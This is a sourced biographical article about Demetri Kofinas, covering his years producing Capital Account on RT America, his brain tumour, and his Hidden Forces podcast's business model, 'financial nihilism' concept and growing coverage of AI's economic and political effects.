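# Demetri Kofinas: from financial television producer to host of Hidden Forces

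## From New York University to Capital Account, 2004 to 2016

Demetri Kofinas is an American media entrepreneur and the host of Hidden Forces, an interview podcast about finance, technology and politics that he founded in 2017. Artificial intelligence has become one of its regular subjects. Show notes from Hidden Forces (2025), for instance, describe a conversation with the journalist Karen Hao about her book on OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Kofinas has a background in finance, which supplies much of the money for AI development, and his interviews bring arguments about AI to listeners who otherwise follow markets.

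Before the podcast, Kofinas worked in financial services, video games, cable television, radio and theatre. For a little over a year, he produced a daily programme for a channel funded by the Russian government. Most public information about this period comes from Kofinas himself, in profiles and a 2015 essay, or from his employer's publicity. The few independent sources mostly help with dates.

### Early jobs

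Kofinas graduated from New York University in 2004. According to *Demetri Kofinas*, a guest page on the site of the investing podcast Top Traders Unplugged, he holds a BA in economics and political science with a minor in psychology. He then worked briefly in financial services. A later profile, on the Hidden Forces page for *Kofinas Answers Audience Questions in First-Ever “Ask Me Anything” Episode*, says he started out "in banking" but does not name the bank.

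His first company was Guerilla Gaming Concepts. His longest biography, published by Hidden Forces, credits him with founding it to develop "a skill gaming middleware platform" for the PlayStation 3, which Sony released in 2006. Skill gaming usually means contests for money or prizes that are decided by ability, not chance. Middleware is software that connects a machine's operating system to the programs that run on it, so the platform could in principle have handled such contests for many games. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research organisation that published one of his early podcast interviews, calls him a co-founder in its profile, *Demetri Kofinas*. Neither profile mentions a finished product.

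In 2008 he moved to Cablevision, a cable company in the New York area, where he worked on designing and developing interactive television applications. According to the profiles, he then moved into financial journalism as his passion for blogging grew into a career.

Kofinas gave a more troubled account in his essay *A tumor stole every memory I had*. Now I Know's newsletter, *The Weekender*, listed it as a Quartz article of September 2015, and downes.ca carries the full text. In the summer of 2009, when he was 28, a scan showed a benign tumour at the base of his brain. Surgery carried serious risks, and he put it off. He wrote that he feared disability would strike "before I had a chance to make my mark on the world", and that he threw himself into work, left his technology job and turned his economics blog into a full-time profession.

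The blog, CoveringDelta.com, led to Covering the Spread, an evening radio programme that he produced and hosted on WNYE (91.5 FM) in New York. He also began to report for RT, the Russian network, on the protests in Greece against the spending cuts and tax rises that accompanied the country's bailout. RT later advertised this as live, round-the-clock coverage. He had started the blog, the radio programme and the live television reporting by the autumn of 2011, within about two years of the diagnosis.

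### Capital Account

RT America (2011) announced Capital Account on 18 October 2011, one day before the first broadcast. The programme aired live from the channel's Washington studios, daily from 4:30 to 5 p.m. Eastern time. Viewers could also stream it from RT's website or find segments on YouTube. RT promised "alternative economic and financial news", and the host, Lauren Lyster, spoke of a perspective that the mainstream media often overlooked. Lyster had covered the Federal Reserve and the International Monetary Fund for RT, and before that had been a senior analyst at an equity research firm in San Francisco.

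A typical edition opened with the day's financial news and then turned to a guest. The episode titles and opening lines in Yidio's streaming guide to *Capital Account* show this format. Lyster begins with a jobs report, a Federal Reserve decision or a European summit, and the title names the economist, fund manager or blogger who has come to discuss it. The producer had to find a guest almost every working day, decide what the conversation should cover and prepare a script that was still current after that afternoon's news. Yidio's numbering starts only in May 2012, seven months after the launch, and reaches 143 by early January 2013, which is more than four editions a week.

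Kofinas wrote in the essay that he was sleeping three hours a day, "writing all the shows and booking every guest". He evidently also appeared on camera, since he recalled people remarking on his dishevelled look and several days of stubble.

Accounts of his role differ. In its launch publicity, RT America called him "producer and contributor", put Lyster's name in the programme's title and credited nobody with inventing it. Later profiles from Hidden Forces and INET describe him as its creator and executive producer, and in the essay he described developing his radio programme into the television show. These descriptions are compatible, since RT wrote its release before the first episode aired, and a producer who shaped the format and ran the bookings might fairly claim to have created the programme. But RT's own words confirm only that he was a producer and contributor. The larger role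 and the claim that he wrote every edition come from Kofinas's own account.

The guest list gives a better idea of the programme than the word "alternative" does. In August 2012 Lyster interviewed Neil Barofsky, who had been the special inspector general for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the fund the US Treasury used to rescue banks in the 2008 crisis. He had just published a book accusing Washington of abandoning ordinary people to save Wall Street. In her introduction, as Yidio records it, Lyster spoke of "taxpayers footing the bill and Wall Street paying less for its crimes". Barofsky returned in December to discuss UBS, which was about to settle charges of rigging the Libor interest rate, and HSBC's penalty over money laundering. He was an insider, but the booking was alternative because Lyster stated as fact, before he had spoken, that the banks had got away with it.

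In December 2012 *Capital Account* interviewed an economist from a different school, Stephanie Kelton, a leading exponent of modern monetary theory. The theory holds that a government issuing its own currency cannot run out of it, so inflation rather than tax revenue limits public spending, and a deficit is acceptable if it is needed to reach full employment. Congress was then debating the "fiscal cliff", a set of tax rises and spending cuts due to take effect at the new year, and many participants assumed that the deficit had to shrink. The interview was unusual enough for television that *MMT on “Capital Account”*, a post on the economics blog Multiplier Effect, pointed readers to it. Three months earlier the programme had featured Alan Simpson, the former senator who had co-chaired President Obama's deficit commission.

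The programme spent a good deal of airtime on gold and silver. In the week before Christmas 2012, two officers of the Gold Anti-Trust Action Committee, a group that accuses banks of holding down the price of precious metals, came on to answer people who called this a conspiracy theory. The last edition in Yidio's list was billed in its title as countering "claims of metals manipulation", so the programme did air the rebuttal, but only after the group's officers had appeared several times.

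The regular guests tended to predict crises. Gerald Celente, a trend forecaster, and Jim Rickards, the author of *Currency Wars*, each appear four times in the list, and the libertarian Lew Rockwell three times. Nigel Farage, then leader of the UK Independence Party, came on twice to attack the European Union. The list also includes Sheila Bair, who had run the agency that insures American bank deposits, the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, and Yanis Varoufakis, an economist who later became Greece's finance minister. These guests agreed on very little. Rockwell wants to abolish the central bank, while the state's power to create money is central to Kelton's theory. Capital Account regularly featured critics of central banks, large banks and the officials who supervised them, whatever the critics' own economic views.

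Capital Account had at least some devoted viewers. Price Signals (2012), an investing blog, named it in January 2012 as one of its new favourite sources of interviews with people "who know what they're talking about", and reposted clips from YouTube through the year. The size of the audience is harder to establish. Kofinas's profiles mention "hundreds of thousands" of viewers over the programme's run and broadcasts in more than 100 countries. The second figure matches the reach that RT America advertised for its entire network, along with some 200 million pay-television viewers in Europe, South Africa and North America. Those figures cover everyone who could receive the channel, so they don't show how many people watched the programme. "Hundreds of thousands" is plausible and fairly modest for more than a year of daily television and YouTube clips, but Kofinas is the only source for it.

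### RT America and the dispute over it

RT America, the US channel of RT, began broadcasting from Washington in 2010. In 2017 it registered under protest with the US Justice Department as a foreign agent. It closed in March 2022, about a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as American distributors dropped it.

*Question That* (2018), an analysis by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, quotes an interview in which RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, compared the need for RT with the need for a defence ministry. She said that in 2008 the ministry fought Georgia while "we were conducting the information war" against the whole Western world. She argued that RT needed funding in peacetime because nobody can start making a weapon once the war has begun.

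Several former staff told The Moscow Times (2017) that RT liked to hire foreigners who were already hostile to Western policy and wanted a platform for challenging the establishment at home. Editors told those who strayed, "this is not our angle". Liz Wahl, an anchor who joined RT America in 2011 and resigned on air in March 2014, said that her superiors told her to egg on guests with anti-American views.

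Other contributors had a different experience. Chris Hedges, a Pulitzer Prize-winning reporter, hosted an interview show on RT America for six years. The journalist Matt Taibbi wrote in *Meet the Censored* (2022) that hardly any of its episodes mentioned Russia or Vladimir Putin directly, and that the few that did were usually unflattering. Abby Martin, another host, told her viewers in March 2014 that Russia's intervention in Ukraine was wrong. She kept her programme into 2015 and maintained that RT still supported her.

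The two sets of recollections conflict less than they seem to. Editors may never object to a host who spends six years covering American prisons and wars, because the network wanted those subjects covered. Martin's case is stronger evidence because she contradicted the Russian government on the question it cared about most.

Capital Account fits the pattern of the hosts who had editorial freedom. The accounts of interference concern reporters and news anchors, and nothing in the programme's titles suggests a Russian line on monetary policy. But a network at "information war" with the West gains something from a daily half-hour in which credible Americans say that their central bank is debasing the currency and their prosecutors protect bankers, even if every guest is sincere and some are right. Kofinas could therefore have been useful to his employer even with complete editorial freedom.

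In 2022 Kofinas discussed the removal of RT from Western platforms on Addison Wiggin's interview podcast, The Wiggin Sessions. The published summary of the episode, *Demetri Kofinas*, lists the topics but gives none of his answers. They include his view of the network's "intentions and ideology" when he was there in 2011, his reasons for leaving, which the summary presents as his own choice, and when deplatforming is justified or dangerous. The summary's recommended reading includes Joshua Yaffa's *Between Two Fires*, a book about ambition and compromise in Putin's Russia.

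That same spring, after YouTube deleted the archive of his show, Hedges asked on Democracy Now!, "Are we better off not hearing what Russia has to say?" He argued that companies such as YouTube should not have the power to take down a channel, whoever funds it.

### The end of the programme and the years after it

Capital Account in its original form ended in January 2013. Yidio's list dates the last edition 4 January, though its dates are often a day early. The Reformed Broker's post *Lauren and Me* announced on 23 January that Lyster was working in New York as a host for Yahoo Finance. According to an email he quoted in the essay, Kofinas was also on his way from Washington to New York in early January.

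It is less clear why Capital Account ended. In the essay, Kofinas wrote only that his show "had ended", but according to the 2022 podcast summary, he chose to leave. Lyster's new job may have been a cause of the show's end or a result of it. RT continued to air finance programmes, and by 10 June 2013 it had reached the twenty-fifth episode of another one, Prime Interest, according to TheTVDB's *The Case of the Headless Agencies and Uncle Sam's Spying Spree* (2013). Bob English, who had twice been a guest on Capital Account, appeared on Prime Interest.

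Kofinas's health was also failing, although he did not give that as the cause. The tumour had caused no obvious trouble for about three years, and he had blamed his memory lapses on lack of sleep. In the fourth year the symptoms became plain. After the programme ended he could no longer remember recent events or read and write properly, and he missed deadlines for editors who had wanted his work. He could not prepare interviews, so he could not work. Surgeons in New York operated on him on 17 June 2013. His reasoning returned almost at once, and the missing memories came back out of order over the following days and weeks. Radiation treatment that summer and autumn prolonged his unemployment.

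The essay reached readers well beyond finance. CBC Radio One, part of Canada's public broadcaster, made a documentary from it. Kofinas later replayed part of the documentary in the Hidden Forces episode *Life, Death, and Rebirth*.

He did not go straight back to markets. He wrote that he lost interest for a while in anything that did not deal directly with the arts, and he looked for work at nonprofit organisations. The job he found most rewarding was producing a conference on death and consciousness. This was evidently the spring 2015 conference of the Art of Dying, an educational initiative whose creation and launch he oversaw. According to Hidden Forces, more than 300 people attended, and the eighteen speakers came from research and from the care of the dying.

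Around the same time, he helped produce his first off-Broadway play, then started OFFLINE, a company that staged modern adaptations of classic works. It put on *Much Ado About Nothing* and *Twelfth Night* at the Soho Playhouse in Lower Manhattan; one of these was presumably the production he announced in the essay for November 2015. *A Midsummer Night's Dream* followed with a summer run at Theatre 80 St. Marks, probably in 2016. According to the biography that mentions this run, he hoped to stage more plays, but the coming launch of Hidden Forces had taken up all his free time.

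## How Hidden Forces is made and paid for

Kofinas announced Hidden Forces in a trailer on 13 February 2017. The first episode, an interview with the technology journalist David Kirkpatrick, followed on 27 February, according to a copy of the show's feed. Jim Rickards, one of Capital Account's most frequent guests, appeared a week later to discuss predicting financial crises. The third guest was Mark C. Taylor, a philosopher of religion, whose conversation ranged from Martin Luther to Friedrich Hayek. Each episode lasted at least an hour and a half, about three times as long as an edition of Capital Account.

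In the trailer, Kofinas asked what makes markets rise and fall, why life sometimes imitates art, and what makes something beautiful. He described his career as "a quest to discover the true nature of my world".

For almost two years the podcast had no paying subscribers, and Kofinas had other work. According to an Institute for New Economic Thinking profile from around 2017, he advised blockchain companies on security by building "theoretical attack frameworks" against systems based on digital tokens, working out how somebody might cheat or break them. He also advised hedge funds and venture capital firms on investing in the same technologies.

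In October 2017 Hidden Forces covered a company in the field where Kofinas worked as a consultant. He devoted episode 22 to Leemon Baird, the inventor of hashgraph, a method by which many computers can agree on a shared record of transactions without a blockchain. On 19 October he moderated an evening in Manhattan with the founders of Swirlds, Baird's company, before an audience of more than 200. The Hidden Forces notes on the two events attribute some of the technical promises to the company, including a speed of more than 300,000 transactions per second. Other praise is in the show's own voice, such as that hashgraph "appears to have solved the problem of scale" and is "a revolution unlike any we have seen" since the early Web. There is no sign that Swirlds paid Kofinas, and he may simply have been excited. But the notes don't mention his consulting, which listeners weighing the praise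 would have wanted to know about.

### From guest to Intelligence Report

Hidden Forces released episode 500, *Why the China Threat Is Overblown*, at the end of September 2026. The guest, Logan Wright, leads research on China's markets at the research firm Rhodium Group and had a forthcoming book, *Broken China*.

Many Hidden Forces guests come on the show because they have a new book. The notes for four of the eight episodes released between mid-January and early March 2026 introduce the guest through a book. Kofinas invites other guests because of the news. In December 2018 he interviewed James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese espionage, because Canada had just arrested the finance chief of the telecoms company Huawei. He invited Patrick Boyle, a finance professor with a popular YouTube channel, after finding that YouTube had cut off the channel's advertising income over its coverage of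 Jeffrey Epstein.

Guests often praise his preparation, though most of that praise appears on his own home page. Better evidence comes from November 2018, when an interview with a former senator who had served on the 9/11 commission fell through at the last minute. Kofinas had prepared enough material to record a monologue instead. It covered the questions he had meant to ask about the Saudi government's role in the attacks, and the previous four decades of American life.

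He used to write elaborate openings too. One, described in the Hidden Forces archive for 2018, introduced an interview with the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein about what makes life worth living. It retold Herodotus's story of Croesus, the rich king who expected the Athenian lawgiver Solon to call him the happiest of men. Kofinas stopped writing these "dreamy intros" because they were too difficult to write consistently, as he explained in Top Traders Unplugged's *Financial Nihilism* (2025).

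Stylianos Nicolaou, who has worked on the show since 2017, edits and engineers the recording. In early 2026, episodes came out three to seven days after the conversation.

Kofinas plans the interview in two halves. In the first hour with Wright, he covered the argument that China's economy is in structural decline. Wright holds that the largest credit expansion in any single country for over a century has exhausted the financial system's ability to produce growth, and that official GDP figures hide this. In the second hour, they discussed how the property collapse has affected households and local governments, and compared China with Japan in the 1990s and the Soviet Union under Brezhnev. Wright then argued that the renminbi does not credibly threaten the dollar, and that the United States and its allies can deter China if they act together.

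The first hour is free, and only subscribers can hear the second. Free listeners therefore hear why Wright thinks China is declining, but have to pay to hear the case for the title's claim that this decline makes China less of a threat.

Running times confirm the split. Six of the eight public episodes from early 2026 lasted between 47 and 55 minutes, although their notes describe a second hour. Kofinas makes exceptions, such as an episode on the protests in Iran that ran for an hour and 41 minutes on the public feed.

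Kofinas began dividing the show into free and paid parts on Christmas Day 2018, when he launched subscriptions and gave away 25 minutes of unheard conversation with the investor Howard Marks. Subscribers initially received extras: "overtime" segments, transcripts and "rundowns", which were presumably his outlines for the interviews. He was still calling the paid audio an overtime feed in May 2021. By November 2023 it had become half of the conversation. The Hidden Forces notes referred to a "second hour", and the public version of an interview with the strategist Edward Luttwak lasted less than 57 minutes.

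Hidden Forces also made two PDFs for episode 500, evidently the transcript and the Intelligence Report. In its membership listing, the company promotes the reports as "analysis and frameworks" that help members make decisions, so it is aiming them at people who will use an interview in their work.

### Subjects and the "financial and cultural lens"

Some of the early episodes had no obvious use to an investor. In the first half of 2017 Kofinas spoke to Ray Monk, the biographer of Ludwig Wittgenstein, about incompleteness, the discovery that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Late in 2019 he discussed the failure of American hegemony and the power of nationalism with John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who argues that great powers compete for security whatever their ideals. Mohamed El-Erian, a former head of the bond manager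 PIMCO, came on in early 2022 to discuss how tighter monetary policy would affect risky investments.

The show's mix of topics has probably become more practical. Of the eight episodes from early 2026, three cover geopolitics, including a scenario in which Russian forces enter the Estonian city of Narva, and three cover investing. The other two cover the power of technology platforms and Epstein's money. None resembles the conversation with Monk, though eight episodes is a small sample.

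Since at least 2021, his biographies have credited him with using "a financial and cultural lens" to connect subjects and challenge consensus, without defining the phrase. In practice, he seems to ask where a powerful institution gets its money and what story persuades people to accept the institution. On Top Traders Unplugged, he borrowed the classicist Elizabeth Vandiver's definition of myths as the stories a society tells itself about itself. He argued that the American story had become one in which people find meaning by making markets more efficient, pushing prices down and raising GDP. He said it stopped working because it was never fulfilling and because the gains were so unequal that people noticed how far behind they were.

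### Financial nihilism

Kofinas's best-known idea applies the same thinking to speculation. He discussed it in May 2021 on the podcast of Grant Williams, a financial commentator, and reissued the conversation on Hidden Forces as *Financial Nihilism, Narrative Investing, & the Hyperreality of Markets* (2021). Williams wrote in his introduction to the episode that Kofinas had explained the concept to him in January 2020, and that he had found it more compelling since, as he watched "wanton gambling" in the markets.

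In 2025, Kofinas described a financial nihilist as someone who "treats the objects of speculation as though they were inherently or intrinsically worthless". He first saw this in cryptocurrencies, where a token's price no longer depended on a company or a stream of income. During and after the pandemic he saw it spread to the stock market, where traders bid up shares in the retailer GameStop and the bankrupt car rental company Hertz as if the shares were casino chips. He thought only a minority of investors behaved this way, but enough to matter.

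Kofinas began to include Tesla as an example of financial nihilism, then took it back because Tesla's investors believed a story about what the company could achieve. In his account, buyers in an ordinary bubble overestimate what an asset is worth, while financial nihilists have no view of its worth and only need somebody else to buy it later at a higher price.

Kofinas did not invent the phrase "financial nihilism." *Financial nihilism and the phenomenon of memecoins* (Sajter and Kuzmić, 2026) cites a writer named Smith who condemned "financial nihilists" in 1883, meaning radicals who wanted to abolish private property. Satyajit Das's *Extreme Money* (2011) has a chapter titled "Financial Nihilism," in which the nihilists are finance professionals. It opens with bankers so rich that they took a long time to notice their secretary was stealing more than £4 million from them.

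Kofinas has a good claim to the term's present meaning. Sajter and Kuzmić date his definition to 2019 and report that people now mostly use the term in his sense. They also found no recorded Google searches for it before March 2024. Travis Kling, who runs a crypto hedge fund, wrote a widely shared essay on the subject that year, so he probably did more than the podcast to spread the phrase.

Kling credited Kofinas with the idea but changed it to describe people who cannot get ahead. By his figures, homes cost about 4.5 times annual income when baby boomers bought them and 7.5 times after the pandemic. He argued that young people who cannot afford those prices turn to bets that might pay ten or fifty times the stake. Some journalists have adopted this version. Money (2026) used the term for young Americans' disenchantment, and explained their bets by quoting Kyla Scanlon, an economic commentator.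 Scanlon wrote that young adults "aren't confused or bamboozled" by the risks but are responding to an economy in which the usual advice no longer works. Kofinas also assumes that the speculators know what they are buying.

Martijn Konings does not discuss Kofinas by name, but his argument in *Capital and Time* is an objection to Kofinas's definition. The book disputes the idea that speculation is a departure from real values. Konings argues that people speculate because they have no fundamental values to fall back on. If he is right, GameStop's buyers merely dropped a pretence that other investors keep up. Kofinas partly concedes this, since he called the traditional link between a share's price and its company "tenuous". He also called the link meaningful, and he is more convincing there, because a share carries a claim on a company's profits and a joke token doesn't.

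It is harder to establish whether buyers think this way. Sajter and Kuzmić studied 20 of the largest memecoins, tokens based on internet jokes, that had survived at least a year. For 17 of them, the median daily return was negative, and the gains came from rare, enormous jumps. One would expect this pattern if people were buying in the hope of a jump, but one cannot tell from prices what buyers believed.

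### Subscriptions, events and advertising

Kofinas first sold subscriptions through Patreon, a site on which audiences pay creators directly, and was still using it in December 2019. By May 2021 he had moved to Supercast, which specialises in paid podcasts. Listeners now sign up on the show's own page, although Supercast still delivers the premium feed to their podcast apps. In February 2026, Hidden Forces offered these tiers:

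| Tier | Price | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Audiophile | $15 a month or $150 a year | Premium feed |
| Super Nerd | $30 a month or $300 a year | Premium feed and, presumably, transcripts and Intelligence Reports |
| Genius | On enquiry | Premium feed, private discussions, question sessions with experts, dinners and other events |

The company also offers a student discount. It does not publish the Genius price, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its income comes from that tier.

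The Genius community meets online on Circle, a platform for private membership groups, where members can question Kofinas and many of his guests directly. Hidden Forces describes them as portfolio managers, policymakers, entrepreneurs and executives. It advertises off-the-record dinners, conferences and retreats in New York, London and Singapore, though according to its subscription page most events take place in New York, the nearest large city to Kofinas's home. These descriptions are promotional, but they suggest that top-tier subscribers pay for introductions to people as much as for audio.

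Hidden Forces does not appear to carry advertising. The notes for episode 500 and for the eight episodes from early 2026 list no sponsor, and their only requests to listeners are to subscribe, leave a review or join the mailing list. A host can read an advertisement without mentioning it in the notes, but podcasts with sponsors usually link to them in the notes.

This is a large change from RT America, where Kofinas once worked. One government funded that network, and former staff recalled editors telling them which angle to take. No Audiophile subscriber can dictate his angle, and he loses very little if one cancels in anger.

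Subscribers can still influence him as a group. Kofinas promises to challenge consensus narratives, so he probably attracts people who already distrust the consensus, and an episode defending it would be harder to sell to them. Genius members have more influence because they deal with him in person and, by the company's account, some of them work in the markets and governments he covers. He cannot name his sources on air for anything he learns at an off-the-record dinner.

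Kofinas also depends somewhat on his guests. Hidden Forces sells its members question sessions with them, and a guest who has had a rough interview may not want to come back for one. There is no public evidence that a guest or subscriber has ever changed an episode. The hashgraph notes are the closest thing to a warning sign of such influence, and Kofinas published them before he had any subscribers.

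### Audience and reception

The praise on the Hidden Forces home page is promotional. The author Luke Burgis calls the show "pound-for-pound the best podcast on the Internet", and Jimmy Soni, also an author, says he has never seen a host prepare harder. Several of the people quoted there have been guests, and Williams has also co-hosted a series of episodes with Kofinas.

The size of the audience is unknown. The audio link for episode 500 passes through Podtrac, a company that counts podcast downloads, so Kofinas presumably has the figures, but the home page does not give them. His 2021 biography says his approach has helped "hundreds of thousands of people" make better decisions, but that figure does not measure the podcast's audience, and it resembles the number he gives for viewers of Capital Account. In early March 2026, the show averaged 4.8 out of 5 on the Swedish version of Apple Podcasts,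 from just 30 ratings.

Independent reviews are also scarce. Kling's essay and the paper by Sajter and Kuzmić are better evidence of Kofinas's standing, because Kling, a crypto fund manager, and the two Croatian economists had no obvious reason to promote the show. But both pieces focus on a single idea, and neither assesses his interviewing.

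## How artificial intelligence became a recurring subject

Kofinas took up advanced AI in the first year of Hidden Forces. On 2 October 2017 he released *Design Philosophy, Superintelligence, Relativism, and Simulation*, an interview with John Borthwick, who runs Betaworks, a company that builds and invests in internet startups. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was one of several topics they discussed. At the time, Kofinas treated AI as a philosophical subject, as he had treated mathematics in his conversation with Ray Monk.

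A year later he was treating artificial intelligence as a form of power. In October 2018 he interviewed the mathematician Hannah Fry about *Hello World*, her book on living with algorithms. The episode notes (Hidden Forces, 2018) describe algorithms as holding the place once held by popes and kings. They also quote Garry Kasparov, who said the chess computer Deep Blue had "suddenly played like a God for one moment" when it beat him in 1997. Fry took a calmer view, advising people to question an algorithm's decisions and hold it accountable for mistakes, as they would with any other source of power.

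The comparison with popes was exaggerated in 2018, when most of the algorithms that affected daily life ranked search results, scored loan applications or recommended videos. Deep Blue could only play chess. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could often do a skilled programmer's work for a day.

### Data, diplomacy and chips

Hidden Forces displays ten past episodes on its home page. Three of them show how AI entered a programme about finance and power.

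The earliest example is Kofinas's interview with Shoshana Zuboff, from about the beginning of 2019. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* argues that companies such as Google collect far more information about people than they need to run their services. They use machine learning to turn the surplus into predictions of what people will do, and sell those predictions to advertisers. This gives them a reason to nudge people's behaviour, because doing so makes the predictions more accurate. The argument treats AI as the technology behind a business model, which suited Kofinas, who likes to ask where powerful institutions get their money.

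Kofinas pursued the theme in February 2026 with Tim Wu, a historian of media and technology, who argued that online platforms now make money by extracting value from their users instead of creating it. Wu's remedies included enforcing antitrust law and regulating platforms as utilities. A month later, Kofinas spoke with Jacob Siegel, an editor at Tablet magazine, about Siegel's theory that the internet has produced a new kind of political regime, which rules by controlling the code and protocols of public debate. Wu mainly criticized the companies, while Siegel also criticized the officials and researchers who set out to counter disinformation.

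In the second home-page episode, from late 2021, Kofinas interviewed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a US government commission on AI and national security, and Dan Huttenlocher, a computing dean at MIT. They discussed *The Age of AI*, which the two guests had written with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. The book argues that AI can reach useful results in ways people do not understand. Its examples include AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and made sacrifices that puzzled experts, and a system that helped MIT researchers find a new antibiotic. The book also warns that military AI will be harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons, since software is easy to copy and hide, and it urges rival governments to discuss limits.

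Schmidt and his co-authors assumed that AI would keep advancing and asked how governments should manage it. They paid much less attention to whether companies like Google should own so much of it. The book came out a year before ChatGPT and discussed GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing a passage of text but unreliable at following instructions, so it is out of date on what language models can do.

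The third episode, from the autumn of 2022, was about chip supply. Chris Miller's book *Chip War* describes how the most advanced processors came to depend on a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds machines that TSMC needs. Whoever controls those companies can slow a rival's AI programme, so semiconductors let Kofinas discuss AI as part of the competition between the United States and China. He had already covered Huawei in 2018. He returned to Chinese technology on Hidden Forces twice in the spring of 2025, with Patrick McGee on how Apple helped build China's advanced manufacturing, and with Kyle Chan on why Chan expects China to dominate high technology.

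OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led Kofinas to bring back Borthwick, his first guest on AI. In Hidden Forces' *How to Think About the Current Moment in A.I* (2023), they discussed whether the immersive future they had talked about in 2017 had arrived, how anyone would know, and what the public, investors and governments should do about it.

### Karen Hao on OpenAI

Kofinas recorded his interview with the journalist Karen Hao on 12 May 2025 and released it a week later, according to Hidden Forces' *Empire of AI* (2025). Hao has a degree in mechanical engineering from MIT and used to cover American and Chinese technology companies for The Wall Street Journal. Kofinas and Hao discussed OpenAI's history, from its idealistic beginnings as a nonprofit, through its billion-dollar deal with Microsoft, to the board's attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

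Hao mainly criticizes OpenAI for pursuing scale, which meant improving its models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data with more computers. In The Nation's *We All Suffer From OpenAI’s Pursuit of Scale* (2025), an interview with Paris Marx released three weeks later, she argued that Altman exploits people and the environment by pursuing scale whatever the consequences. She also thought this pursuit had crowded out research into more inventive kinds of AI.

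Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* takes its title from a comparison between AI companies and the colonial empires of the nineteenth century. New Books Network's *Karen Hao, "Empire of AI"* summarises her argument that the companies resemble those empires in their aims, methods and power, and that they take resources from many people, concentrate the wealth, and present their own interests as everyone's. In The Nerd Reich's *AI Empire and Tech's Quest for Power*, Hao described Silicon Valley and the US government as allies for now, "each trying to subsume the other".

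On jobs, Hao relies on OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "They are out for people's jobs," she told Marx, according to StationLM's transcript. She also said that "boomers", who want to build AI quickly, and "doomers", who fear it will be catastrophic, each believed Altman was one of them. Hao took this as evidence that he told different people different things.

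OpenAI has answered some of this, though mostly not in reply to Hao. Its 2018 charter, which contains the definition of AGI, also commits the company to making AGI benefit all of humanity. In March 2024 OpenAI said a law firm's review had found that Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. A week before Kofinas recorded the interview, OpenAI dropped an earlier plan and announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business. Altman posted on X that the company had cooperated with only two of the books then coming out about it, neither of them Hao's.

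Hao's claim about jobs is well founded, since a company that reached OpenAI's stated goal could replace a great many workers, whatever it did with the profits. The story about boomers and doomers is weaker evidence, because it fits a man who flatters everyone but also one who thinks AI is both dangerous and worth building, which was OpenAI's public position. The comparison with empire works best for the data and labour that go into the models. It works less well for their users, who can stop using them, an option people under colonial rule rarely had. Hao seems to accept this limit, since INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports her saying that AI's direction is not inevitable and that consumers can put pressure on technology companies.

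The public notes don't mention Kofinas challenging Hao. Hidden Forces promotes the episode as a guide to "the private concentration of power" and to the "levers we still have to steer it", which is close to Hao's own view. Other notes do mention disagreement. In October 2026, Hidden Forces advertised that Kofinas and Grant Williams had challenged an economist's research on young people's finances "where it may be weakest". Kofinas may well have challenged Hao too, but the company did not advertise it.

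### Jobs, wealth and violence

AI took up much more of the programme in 2026. The table gives a rough count for four periods, based on the notes. AI counts as a main subject if it appears in the title or takes up about half of the notes. The 2026 figures are minimums because some of the notes circulate in shortened form.

| Period | Episodes | AI as a main subject | AI as a smaller topic |
|---|---|---|---|
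| October to December 2018 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-April to early June 2025 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| January to 1 June 2026 | 28 | 5 | 2 |
| Late September to November 2026 | 11 | 2 | 3 |

The change is clearest between mid-April and the start of June, when AI was a main subject of one of eleven episodes in 2025 and four of eight in 2026.

Will Manidis appeared on Hidden Forces on 11 May 2026. He co-founded ScienceIO, a healthcare AI company, sold it and became an investor in young companies. He told Kofinas that Western secular institutions can no longer provide order or meaning, and that religious faith and political violence are returning to fill the gap. He said AI makes this worse because its profits are going to a few people in a few places, while far more of the population shared in the gains from earlier technologies.

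Manidis compared the present with the industrial revolutions and the labour violence that came before the American New Deal reforms of the 1930s. He expects a new social contract, but thinks people will attack data centres, power lines and one another before they get it. He also foresees a left-wing coalition of aggrieved office workers, and job losses in the Asian countries that do outsourced work for Western companies. Hidden Forces placed this argument in the second hour, so free listeners heard mostly about his background and theology.

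Schmidt, Hao and Manidis all expect AI to change who holds power. Schmidt hopes governments and experts can manage the change, while Hao wants the public to resist the companies' version of it. Manidis seems to regard upheaval as close to unavoidable, although his own historical example only partly supports this view. American workers fought bloody strikes before the New Deal, but elections and legislation produced the settlement.

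Other guests gave reasons to doubt the steps that lead to his conclusion. John Burn-Murdoch, the chief data reporter of the Financial Times, discussed research on the fall in entry-level hiring. He and Kofinas considered why it matters that this fall began before large language models arrived. That timing would mean AI could not have started the fall, though it could still be making it worse. The economist Manoj Pradhan drew on the work of the labour economist David Autor and on his own use of AI tools in research. He argued that AI affects office work so widely that its consequences for inequality may differ from those of earlier technologies.

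On 1 June, Kofinas interviewed Alap Shah, a hedge fund manager who believes that AI is a different category of technology, so history is a poor guide to its effect on employment. Shah and Manidis agree about the danger, but their methods conflict because Manidis's forecast depends on a historical parallel.

### The investment boom

Hidden Forces also began to cover AI as an investment. In late 2025, Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist who publishes the annual State of AI Report, reviewed the year's technical advances with Kofinas. On 15 December, Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, discussed whether AI was a bubble.

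The two fullest treatments of the subject came a week apart in the autumn of 2026 and reached different conclusions. One was an interview with the technology investor Paul Kedrosky, which Kofinas titled "The Most Dangerous Investment Cycle In History". Kedrosky argued that the AI boom combines features that earlier booms had separately: easy credit, property speculation, a technology with grand promises attached, and an arms race with China. The leading AI companies also depend on a small number of customers for much of their revenue. If spending collapsed, he feared a slump like Japan's after 1990, in which companies and households pay down debt for years instead of spending. Even people who own broad index funds would suffer, because a few AI-related companies now make up so much of the market.

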